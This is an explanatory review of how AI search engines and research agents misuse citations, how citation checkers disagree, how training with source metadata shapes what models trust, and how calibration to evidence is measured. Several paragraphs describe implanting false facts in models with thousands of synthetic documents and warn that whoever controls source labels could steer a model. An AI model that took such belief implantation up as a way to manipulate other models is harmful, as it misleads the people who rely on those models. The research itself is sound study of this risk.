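In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to AI search engines and to research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One recorded which sources the answer cited for each statement, and the other recorded which sources a language model judged to support it.

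From these grids they calculated two error measures that are easy to confuse. Unsupported statements are relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, whether or not the answer cites anything for them. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement:

citation accuracy = citations that support their statement / all citations.

| System, August 2025 | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
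|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

YouChat did well on one measure and badly on the other, which is possible if many of its unsupported statements have no citation. A user who only clicks on the links would overrate the answer as a whole.

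Several of these numbers look unreliable. GPT-5 Deep Research scores exactly 87.5% on three other measures (relevant statements, necessary sources and citation thoroughness), and its 12.5% is 100% minus that number. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. The text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% instead of 50.3%. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile, since its average answer had about three accurate citations but almost no supported relevant statements. The judge's verdicts correlated with human ones at only 0.62. The table is good evidence that unsupported statements were common in 2025, but weak evidence for the exact ranking.

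More recent work suggests that agents now rarely invent references but still misuse real ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) finds that almost all the papers that research agents cited on biomedical questions exist. But of 4,649 real citations, 15.9% didn't support the claim they were cited for. The judge in this test read only the title and abstract, so some of those claims may be supported only in the full text, as many of the curators' statements about the amoeba *Dictyostelium* were.

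*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes results from another benchmark, in which 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search led to a page that supported the claim.

### Checkers that disagree

The 15.9% for agents and the 16.9% for human authors are not directly comparable, because the human figure includes small factual slips and the result depends heavily on who or what does the checking. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same set of AI answers. The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker.

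To see why, Goo and colleagues tested the checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages. The most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but rejected only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest rejected 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted 25% of the supported ones. They conclude that the higher rates come mostly from strict checkers rejecting good citations.

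The checkers also flagged different citations. Among the three that give a graded score, agreement on what to flag was between 0.27 and 0.30 for each pair. If two of them each flagged 100 citations, fewer than a third would be the same. Checkers can disagree when an AI summary turns "was effective in this study" into "is effective", because a strict checker would call the citation unsupported and a lenient one would accept it.

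Goo and colleagues propose using citations that people have labelled as unsupported to choose a checker's cut-off. If the checker scores each citation by how well the source supports it, the user can set the cut-off high enough to catch, say, 90% of the unsupported ones. This gives a known catch rate, which a percentage of unsupported citations alone doesn't. The guarantee holds only if new unsupported citations are like the labelled ones, and a weak checker will also flag many good citations.

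### From the abstract to the full text

Checking every paper in full is slow, and the text is often unavailable, but checking only abstracts will miss support elsewhere in the paper. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with the abstract, which GPT-5.4 classifies as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not containing enough information. In the last case, the system looks for the full text, selects the two passages closest to the claim and has GPT-4 decide from those.

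The system uses GPT-5.4 for the abstracts because it was cautious. It answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported, but this does little harm if the system then checks the full text. When the abstract was insufficient, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the claim supported 34% of the time, and the system would have stopped without checking the full text.

DeepSciVerify settled 67% of cases from the abstract alone. It labelled 86.7% of the test claims correctly, against 82.2% for the best model given only abstracts. That is a difference of about four of the 91 test claims, so it could be due to chance. The benchmark also pairs each claim with an abstract. If its "not enough information" labels refer only to that abstract, the system would be marked wrong whenever it correctly found support in the full text.

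DeepSciVerify's more serious limitation is that it never opens the full text when the abstract seems to settle the question. Thelwall found that authors often word their main claim more strongly in the abstract than in the discussion. If an abstract exaggerates, the system will approve a citation that repeats the exaggeration without checking the discussion for qualifications. For claims about how well a treatment works, it would be safer to check the full text even when the abstract supports the citation.

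### Originals and reposts

A citation can pass all of these checks and still point to a copy. If a chatbot cites the health blog for the claim that the plant extract lowers blood pressure, the page exists, the address is right, and the text supports the claim. DeepTRACE would count the citation as accurate. The user would have no sign that the blog had copied a news story based on a preprint, or that the journal version reports a smaller effect.

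DeepTRACE's measure of necessary sources comes closest to detecting this. It is the share of listed sources that an answer needs in order to cover all its supported statements. If an answer lists both an article and its repost, one of them counts as unnecessary. GPT-5 with web search scored 32.8% and Perplexity Deep Research 5.5%, so most of their sources were unnecessary by this measure. But a source also counts as unnecessary if it supports no statement, or if it is a second, independent trial with the same result. If an answer lists only the repost, the repost counts as necessary.

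These audits therefore don't show how often AI search cites reposts in place of originals. To measure this, researchers could start with claims whose first publication they know, save all the search results, and trace each cited page back to its source. They should separate cases where the search returned the original but the model cited a copy from cases where the search never returned the original, because better training of the model might fix the first problem but can't fix the second.

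## Training models to learn which sources to believe

A model has to learn how much to trust different sources before it can prefer an original to its reposts. Ordinary training doesn't teach this directly, but a model could still learn it indirectly if knowing which sources tend to be right helps it predict other text. Developers can also add information about the source to the training data.

### What repetition teaches

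Ordinary training teaches a model how often facts and names appear together. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* by further training three open models on text about 50 pairs of invented people. The two people in each pair shared four facts. Suppose Anna and Boris went to the same college and won the same prize, but the training text mentions the college more often for Anna and the prize more often for Boris. A question that mentions the college might then make the model favour Anna, even though Boris went there too.

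Frequency affected which name the models preferred, and the effect grew with the imbalance. Tong and colleagues scored how much a model's preference between the two names changed when the question mentioned one fact instead of the other, in units of log-probability per token. From the smallest imbalance to the largest, the score rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3, from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2. A score of 0.564 means that switching facts changes the relative probability of the names by a factor of about 1.8 per token. The effect was large in Ministral-3 and slight in Llama-3.2. No document in the experiment was more reliable than any other, so the result doesn't show whether reliability could offset the effect of frequency.

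*Rewriting History* (2025) finds that adding pretraining documents that state a fact makes a model more likely to learn it, and removing them makes it less likely, though neither is guaranteed to work. Ahdritz and Kleiman note that a model seldom sees two documents on the same subject together during training. It can therefore detect a disagreement between a preprint and its journal version only by comparing the new text with what it has already learned.

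### Right answers against equally common wrong ones

If a model learned only how often answers appear in its training data, one that saw as many wrong answers as right ones would be equally likely to give either. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models trained from scratch on worked mathematics problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

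The usual way of measuring the preference is misleading. Suppose that half the texts about 17 × 6 give the answer 102, while the other half are split evenly among ten different wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives 102 a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. Anyone who compares 102 with a single wrong answer will conclude that the model favours the truth by ten to one. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

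share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong answer *i*)].

For a model that only copies frequencies, this share is 50% however many wrong answers there are.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a 59.0% share of the probability. Comparing the correct answer with only the one error in the training text would have given 77.6%. The model's preference for the correct answer was real, but measured from 50%, it was about a third as large as that comparison would have implied. Smaller models showed no preference on this measure, partly because they also gave probability to answers that never occurred in the text.

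The advantage disappears when the errors are consistent. Suppose everyone who gets 17 × 6 wrong writes 62 because they forget to carry, and they make the same mistake in every other multiplication. The false method is then about as easy to learn as the true one. Krestnikov found this pattern in larger models too, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

| Errors in the training text | Correct answer's share |
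|---|---|
| Random | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| Varied, but predictable from one digit of the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

The models in the last row may just have been less sure of the arithmetic, without preferring the errors. In the model studied most closely, the correct answer still had about 65% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the training text would have used. The middle row has an exception. When the false rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, the 86-million-parameter model gave the right answer a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

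The title refers to the idea that a model under pressure to compress might favour the truth. Predicting text well is closely related to compressing it, and one correct rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. But when Krestnikov made the false rule longer to store, the correct answer's share didn't rise. In another test, replacing one false rule with two raised the model's success in one-to-one comparisons from 47% to 79%, but the summed share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the wrong answers. The revised paper no longer treats this test as evidence and keeps compression only as the motivation.

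Models also prefer consistent errors once these outnumber correct solutions. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs.

For scientific papers, this suggests that errors do less harm when they differ from copy to copy than when the same error is repeated. If ten scans of a table each misread a number differently, each wrong number appears only once, and the right one may still be the model's most likely answer. If three hundred websites copy the preprint's −4.0 mmHg, the same figure appears three hundred times. This extrapolates from arithmetic, where a model can learn a general rule, to single facts, which it has to memorise. But nothing in these results suggests that training would filter out the repeated figure.

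### Random tags and trusted sources

The idea that training might teach a model which sources to trust comes largely from an experiment first posted in 2023. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. The first was definitions linking an alias to a person, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that represents a source and "xyz" is the alias. The second was questions and answers that referred to the people only by alias, for example stating that xyz was a queen.

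One tag marked definitions that always matched the answers, and the other marked definitions that never did. For example, if a definition with the unreliable tag identified "abc" as Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else. Both tags were meaningless strings, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting definitions with answers in other documents.

In a second stage of training, the model saw correct definitions of new aliases. One third of the definitions had the reliable tag, one third had the unreliable tag, and one third had a new tag for comparison. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new people. It answered slightly better when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one, and the difference was statistically clear. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well,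 but it made more use of those from the reliable source, even though the second stage included no questions that could have rewarded it for doing so.

The effect was larger in bigger models and also appeared in a model trained from scratch and in an image classifier. However, it disappeared when the person's name did not come last in the definition.

However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. It may have learned to distrust the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one, but they don't know the reason. When they merged the two stages, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

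In another variation, which is relevant to retractions, the researchers made the tags imperfect, so the good source was sometimes wrong and the bad one sometimes right. When the tags were correct 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions from the good source than on right definitions from the bad one, even though the questions and answers contradicted the wrong ones. A model that had learned to trust a journal this way might keep relying on a false finding in it despite contrary evidence elsewhere.

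The model also seems to have stored little information about the tags. With the standard word order, a probe trained on its activations could not identify which tag had introduced an alias. If real models work the same way, a model could discount a weak source during training and still be unable to tell a user where the claim came from.

These studies all used artificial data, and later evidence from more natural text is less encouraging. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had Claude revise the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, fictional or missing. These changes did not affect how far the models adopted the false facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced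 adoption on some tests, but it also changed much more of the text.

The two experiments are compatible. In the main version of Krasheninnikov's experiment, each definition began with a tag that, during the first stage, perfectly predicted whether the definition was right. In the cake documents, names were scattered through the text and all the documents agreed with each other. Repeating a single claim across up to 40,000 documents may also have outweighed any effect of credibility, which fewer documents might have revealed. Slocum and colleagues usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to get a model to start treating a false fact as true.

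Extra reasoning at answer time didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues prompted models to think critically about how reliable their knowledge was and made them reason for longer, but the false facts mostly persisted in their answers. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

Models learn something about the reputation of sources from ordinary training. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models trained on images and text associate eight news outlets with different levels of credibility, partly in line with a published rating. Models can also use a track record supplied in context. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports a finding by Zhou and colleagues that models can adjust their trust in other agents based on past interactions. But a model that associates an outlet with low credibility may still have learned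 that outlet's claims as firmly as any other source's.

### Putting a web address before each document

Metadata conditioning is a more direct approach, in which developers put information about a document before its text during training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trace the idea to an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that marking high-credibility documents with a special token could help and suggested that web domains might work similarly.

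Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled real web text with its source. For the first 90% of training, they put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document. The model could use this line to predict the document but did not have to predict the line itself. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would learn to work without them. A model that always had the address in training did much worse when tested without one.

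A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with web addresses on 160 billion tokens of text averaged 56.7% across ten tests. A normally trained model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once, but they found gains in models of four sizes and with three collections of web text.

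Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi got more mixed results. When they kept web addresses on 90% of the text throughout training, their model needed 40% less data to match a normally trained one, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, its average score was 46.9%, against 46.7% for normal training. Removing the addresses late in training, as Gao and colleagues had done, brought no gain. The two groups used different data, models and testing software, which could explain why their results differ.

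Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer a reason why the examples mattered. They trained models on strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined a string's grammar. Depending on the run, labels in front of the string revealed none, one, three or all five choices. In runs with labels, about half the strings had theirs hidden. At test time, every model continued a string without labels. The table shows how often the result was grammatical.

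| Choices revealed in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given prompts of only five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels nearly always failed. They had relied on the labels to identify the grammar and were bad at inferring it from short text. With longer prompts they caught up, and those trained with one or three labels did slightly better than the model trained without any.

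Users often ask short questions, such as "Does this extract lower blood pressure?", that give a model few clues about whether its answer should draw on a journal or a health blog. Real text is much richer than these grammars, though. Developers also train chatbots on conversations after pretraining, and Gao and colleagues did not study how that training interacts with the addresses.

### Why steering is not scepticism

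Starting a prompt with a web address can change what a model writes. Gao and colleagues tested their model on common-sense questions without giving it worked examples. It got 60.9% right when the prompt began with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with 4chan's address. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made the model less likely to write toxic text.

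These are useful effects, but they don't show that the model discounts what it learned from weak sources. It may only have learned what kind of text each site publishes. For a question without an address, a model that has learned its training text perfectly gives

P(answer | question) = Σ P(source | question) × P(answer | question, source),

where the sum runs over all sources. Suppose that 90% of the text about the plant extract comes from blogs that report a drop of 4 mmHg, and 10% from journals that report 2.5. With a journal's address in front, the model says 2.5. Without one, it says 4 with a probability of 90%, because the weights reflect how much each source wrote, regardless of how reliable it is. To be sceptical, the model would have to give the blogs less weight than their share of the text.

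Better test scores don't settle this either. Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and got the same average score of 56.7%. The model therefore needed to know only which documents belonged together, not what the address meant. It could still have worked out from the documents which groups were more useful, as Krasheninnikov's model did with its random tags. Gao and colleagues consider this possible, but they also suggest that the model may have organised the text better without learning anything about quality.

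An experiment could tell these explanations apart. Researchers would invent a few hundred findings, assign each at random to an address with a good or bad record, and add equal numbers from each group to the training text. Then they would ask the model about the findings without giving any address. If it repeated findings from both groups equally often, it would have learned to imitate the sources without discounting those with bad records.

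Some developers already train with such information. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a released model, describes adding a line before each training text that gives the text's type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. None of these fields gives a paper's review or retraction status. *MAPLE* (2026) finds that keeping information about origin in news text has a modest but consistent benefit when the right answer depends on the country. It suggests trying the same with publication dates and source types, which would be closer to what a model needs to weigh scientific papers.

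### Training a model to ignore repetition

Repetition also affects models when they answer. In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, models favoured government records over social media posts until a post appeared twice. Telling the models to disregard repetition only partly solved this, so the researchers trained the smallest Gemma model they had tested (4 billion parameters) to disregard it.

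They used two copies of the model. The teacher stayed fixed and saw each pair of conflicting tables once. The student saw the same pair, both as it was and with one of the tables repeated, and learned to give the teacher's answer in both cases. In symbols, training minimised

0.2 × *D*(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, student with repetition),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences and the second penalises any change caused by the repeated table.

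The training examples named only newspapers and individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs. The later figures also reflect the effect of a prompt to consider the sources' credibility.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for government without repetition, before → after |
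|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by almost 80% in both conflicts. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government record over an unsourced one, and its preference for government sources over social media grew.

The method teaches the student to keep the teacher's preferences, whether or not they are sensible, so a model that trusts a famous journal too much will continue to do so. The repeated tables were also exact copies, whereas a blog usually rewrites a news story, and nobody has tested whether the training carries over to rewritten text. The training also doesn't change what the model already absorbed in pretraining, including from the three hundred copies.

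### What a status label for papers would need

A label giving a paper's evidential status would be more specific than a web address, because arXiv also holds reviewed papers and journal sites also hold retracted ones. The label has to describe the individual paper and version. Krasheninnikov's model followed a usually reliable tag even when the tag was wrong, so labels for whole journals could make retracted papers more persuasive.

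Developers could take much of this from existing records. Preprint servers list versions and often link to the journal article, and OpenAlex had flagged nearly all the retracted papers that Gracia checked. An automatic quality score would be a poor substitute. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used scores from a program trained on another language model's ratings of how educational web pages are, and a fabricated trial in proper academic form might score well.

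Their results suggest that the label should be detailed. When they put a score rounded to one of three levels before each document, the model learned no faster than usual, but a score at least ten times finer cut the data it needed by 40%. The rounded score helped somewhat when it came after the document and the model had to predict it. These figures measure how quickly a model learned general knowledge, so they are only a hint about how models learn which sources to trust. Still, a label such as "journal version, reviewed, corrected in 2025" gives a model more to learn from than "reviewed".

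The label also has to stay with the text, because training software cuts long documents into pieces. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues used pieces of 4,096 tokens and repeated the metadata before each one. At that length, a paper of 8,000 words would fill about three pieces, and a "not peer reviewed" notice that appeared only on the first page would be missing from the other two.

Retractions are harder to handle, because labels in the training data can't reflect retractions issued after the data was collected. Deleting the retracted paper before the next round of training isn't enough, since other papers still cite its findings, and *Rewriting History* shows that models sometimes learn a fact even after the relevant documents are removed. Adding the retraction notice may not be enough either. If it takes thousands of documents to implant a false fact, one short notice is unlikely to outweigh a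 finding repeated on hundreds of pages.

Looking up the status when the model answers and adding it to the context would be more practical, but the model would need training to act on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) shows that this kind of training can work to some extent. The researchers placed a fact in a marked block before each training document and wrote the documents as if the fact were true. The trained models accepted the facts in the block more firmly than untrained models did, but they still gave way when a user argued with them over several turns.

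That success involved false facts, so it also shows that whoever controls the label could make a model reject a sound paper or accept a bad one. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues for a similar reason that reliability labels shouldn't decide a fact-checking model's verdict. Credibility ratings are also more open to dispute than retractions, which are a matter of record. Even a correct label doesn't indicate how confident a model should be. Training on scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities is meant to teach that.

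Developers have to deal with duplicates before any of this can work, because hundreds of unlabelled copies will probably outweigh one labelled original. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough. Slocum and colleagues found that, when tested with direct questions, a model adopted a false fact about as well from paraphrases of one text as from varied documents. The varied documents had a clear advantage only when the model had to apply the fact more widely. Deduplication software that ignores sources might also delete the journal article and keep the blog's copy. Schuster and colleagues warn against removing repeated information without considering its source.

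A better method would trace each copy to the study behind it, using the DOI or trial registration number where the text gives one. Each copy could then get the study's label, and developers could give all the copies together the training weight of a single report. For the plant extract, the news stories and reposts would count as one trial, labeled to show that the journal version had replaced −4.0 with −2.5. A second trial by a different team would keep its own label and full weight, even if its abstract were almost the same.

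## Measuring and training calibration to the strength of evidence

A model could learn how much a label such as "preprint, not peer reviewed" should lower its confidence by giving a probability for each of many claims and receiving a score once researchers know which ones held up. What it learns depends on how the score works and how the claims differ.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

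Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *Y*<sub>i</sub>)²,

where *N* is the number of claims, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability given to claim *i*, and *Y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A model that gives the plant extract an 80% chance of working scores 0.04 if it works and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only an honest probability gets the best expected score. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability *q* and the model states *p*. Its expected score is

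*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is the same whatever the model answers, and the second is zero only when *p* = *q*. The squaring is essential because, if the score were the plain gap between *p* and *Y*, a model that should say 70% would get an expected score of 0.42 for saying so, worse than the 0.30 for saying 100%, and training would teach it to exaggerate.

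### Calibrated but blind to status

Suppose that 100 claims come in equal numbers from two sources. One source is right 70% of the time and the other 40%, so 55 of the claims are true. A model that ignores the source can give every claim 55%. It is perfectly calibrated, because 55% of the claims to which it gives 55% are true. A model that gives 70% to claims from the first source and 40% to those from the second is perfectly calibrated too. Only the Brier score separates them:

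- 55% for every claim: 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475
- 70% and 40%: ½ × (0.7 × 0.3) + ½ × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.225

A standard decomposition shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that are true, so it is 0.2475 for both models, and both have zero calibration error. Resolution measures how well a model's probabilities separate true claims from false ones. It is zero for the first model and 0.15² = 0.0225 for the second, because each source's success rate is 15 percentage points from the average. Someone who checked only calibration would miss that the first model assigned the same probability to claims from every source.

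This difference is also easy to miss because of chance variation. A test would need about 310 such claims to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant advantage for the second model.

A public competition shows the same decomposition on real forecasts. Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* describes the competition, in which the Center for Open Science asked teams to build automated methods that predict whether a claim will replicate. In the first round, none of the 10 teams beat the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. All 15 teams beat it in the second round, and 8 of 15 did in the third. The next table compares the claims that the teams' methods scored in the highest fifth with those they scored in the lowest fifth.

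| Round | Claims | Replicated, top fifth | Replicated, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 61% | 29% |

In round 1 the gap was only four points. The methods in round 3 still separated the claims fairly well, but their calibration was worse, and the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than predicted. These results somewhat overstate the teams' performance, because they include only each team's best set of predictions.

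Human experts seem to have some sense of which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (2026) asked experts and models to predict the outcomes of experiments. The experts were right 5% of the time on questions they considered infeasible to answer and 80% of the time on those they considered feasible. The models' judgements of feasibility predicted their accuracy poorly.

### Weighing biological results

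*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, the largest test of how models weigh scientific results. EDB-Bio draws on three public databases, which cover how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. It has 96,000 training episodes, 32,000 for each field, and 6,000 more for testing.

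Each episode has a hypothesis and up to 16 related results. A real measurement, hidden from the model, decides whether the hypothesis counts as true. In one episode, the hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The same drug had lowered the gene's activity in a lung line and raised it by a similar amount in a skin line. Of the other four results, one showed no clear effect from a different drug in the stomach line, and three were unrelated. The hidden measurement supported the hypothesis, but a sensible reader of these six results couldn't have been confident that it would.

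Igoe and colleagues made half the hypotheses true and varied how much useful evidence each episode contained. They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, and trained three versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0. In the table, the calibration gap is the average difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The ranking score is the chance that a model gives a random true hypothesis a higher probability than a random false one.

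| Model | Brier score | Calibration gap | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 0.250 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.334 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

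Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well but got worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50% would have. Their probabilities were usually too low.

This may reflect the benchmark more than how the models weigh evidence. In the original drug data, only about 9% of measurements show a significant effect, and in the gene data, the cells need the gene in 9.7% of the pairs of gene and cell line. Half the benchmark's hypotheses were true, but the models weren't told this in the standard prompt. Results that justify a 70% probability when half of all hypotheses are true would justify only 21% if one in ten were true. A model that assumed realistic rates could therefore weigh every result correctly and still score badly.

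The results by field fit this explanation. Opus 5 scored 0.338 on drugs and 0.292 on genes, but 0.202 on genetic associations, where the database consists mostly of positive findings. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved somewhat but the ranking got worse. They also corrected each model's probabilities with a simple formula, fitted to half the test episodes in each field and applied to the other half. This brought Opus 5 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.206. The classifier version of Ibis0 improved only to 0.171 but stayed ahead, so it had learned more from training than the right average probability.

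### How Ibis0 learned

Two versions of Ibis0 learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was

1 − (*p* − *Y*)²,

which is 1 minus the Brier score for a single hypothesis. An answer without a readable probability got −1. One version reasoned in writing before answering and the other gave only a number. The third version, the classifier, produced its probability directly from the model's activations and learned from a different proper scoring rule.

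Reasoning helped Qwen3 before training but not afterwards, and the version of Ibis0 that answered immediately did slightly better than the version that reasoned first. Evidently a model can learn to give well-calibrated probabilities on this task without working through the results in writing.

Ibis0 partly learned to predict answers without weighing the evidence. In genetics, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it saw any results, and seeing all 16 results raised that by only 5 percentage points. On genes, it started near 50% and gained 18 points, which is better evidence that it used the results.

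Some of the test answers also appeared as evidence in training or validation episodes. This was true of 53% of the hidden measurements in genetics, 10% for genes and under 1% for drugs. Removing the affected test episodes changed the average Brier scores of the Ibis0 models by at most 0.005, so this overlap doesn't explain their advantage.

### Over-reaction to single results

A model can get a good overall score and still respond too strongly to each result. To measure this, Igoe and colleagues asked the model for a new probability after every result and recorded the change in log-odds. This change is the logarithm of the Bayes factor the model implicitly gave that result. They then compared these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true.

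Their measure is a slope, β. If β is 1, the changes are the right size on average. If it is below 1, the model over-reacts, and multiplying each change in log-odds by β would correct it. For example, suppose a result makes a model multiply its odds by 10:

| Model | β | Factor the outcomes justify |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.89 | 7.8 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.41 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.13 | 1.3 |

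Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were between 0.13 and 0.89. The classifier had the best Brier score but over-reacted more than the other two versions of Ibis0, so training on the final score doesn't guarantee that a model gives each result the right weight.

The measure probably exaggerates over-reaction in models that write out their probabilities, because Igoe and colleagues took one answer at each step, and such answers vary between attempts even when the evidence stays the same. They also left out steps at which the probability didn't change, which made up 68% of steps for the version of Ibis0 with a β of 0.89. That version's changes were about the right size, but β doesn't show whether it should have changed its probability more often.

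Although Opus 5 over-reacted to single results, its odds on the correct answer had risen by a factor of only about 1.4 after 16 results, the smallest increase of any model tested. In the drug data, it also gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects than to measurements of the gene in question.

### What carried over to a new field

Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third to see whether its training carried over to a new field. The last two columns show how much of the improvement from full training remained.

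| Field left out | Brier score, untrained Qwen3 | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Genes | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

Calibration mostly carried over, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. The study's design may explain much of the calibration, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge, because half the hypotheses in every field were true. A model that had only learned to answer near 50% would also look better calibrated in the third field. Training on gene data is therefore unlikely to teach a model how to judge blood pressure trials.

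EDB-Bio varies the results and their relevance, but not their publication status. Every result comes from a database in a uniform format, and none is labelled as a preprint, an abstract without its paper, or a retracted finding. A model could score perfectly and still ignore a "not peer reviewed" label. Igoe and colleagues suggest using the same approach to study how models respond to missing detail, notes on methods and conflicts of interest, which would come much closer to testing this.

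### Grading evidence by explicit rules

Developers could also have a model grade the evidence step by step instead of learning from outcomes. Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) tried this in *CalBrief* on 16 small collections of AI research papers. They hand-checked 96 conclusions drawn from these collections and labelled the support as moderate for 61 and weak for 35.

Their system, also called CalBrief, identified each paper's role and any gaps in the evidence. Fixed rules then turned this information into one of four labels: moderate, weak, uncertain or insufficient evidence. The system matched the human label for 3 of the 96 conclusions. Labelling everything "moderate" would have matched 61, and Kimi-K2.6, asked directly, matched 66.

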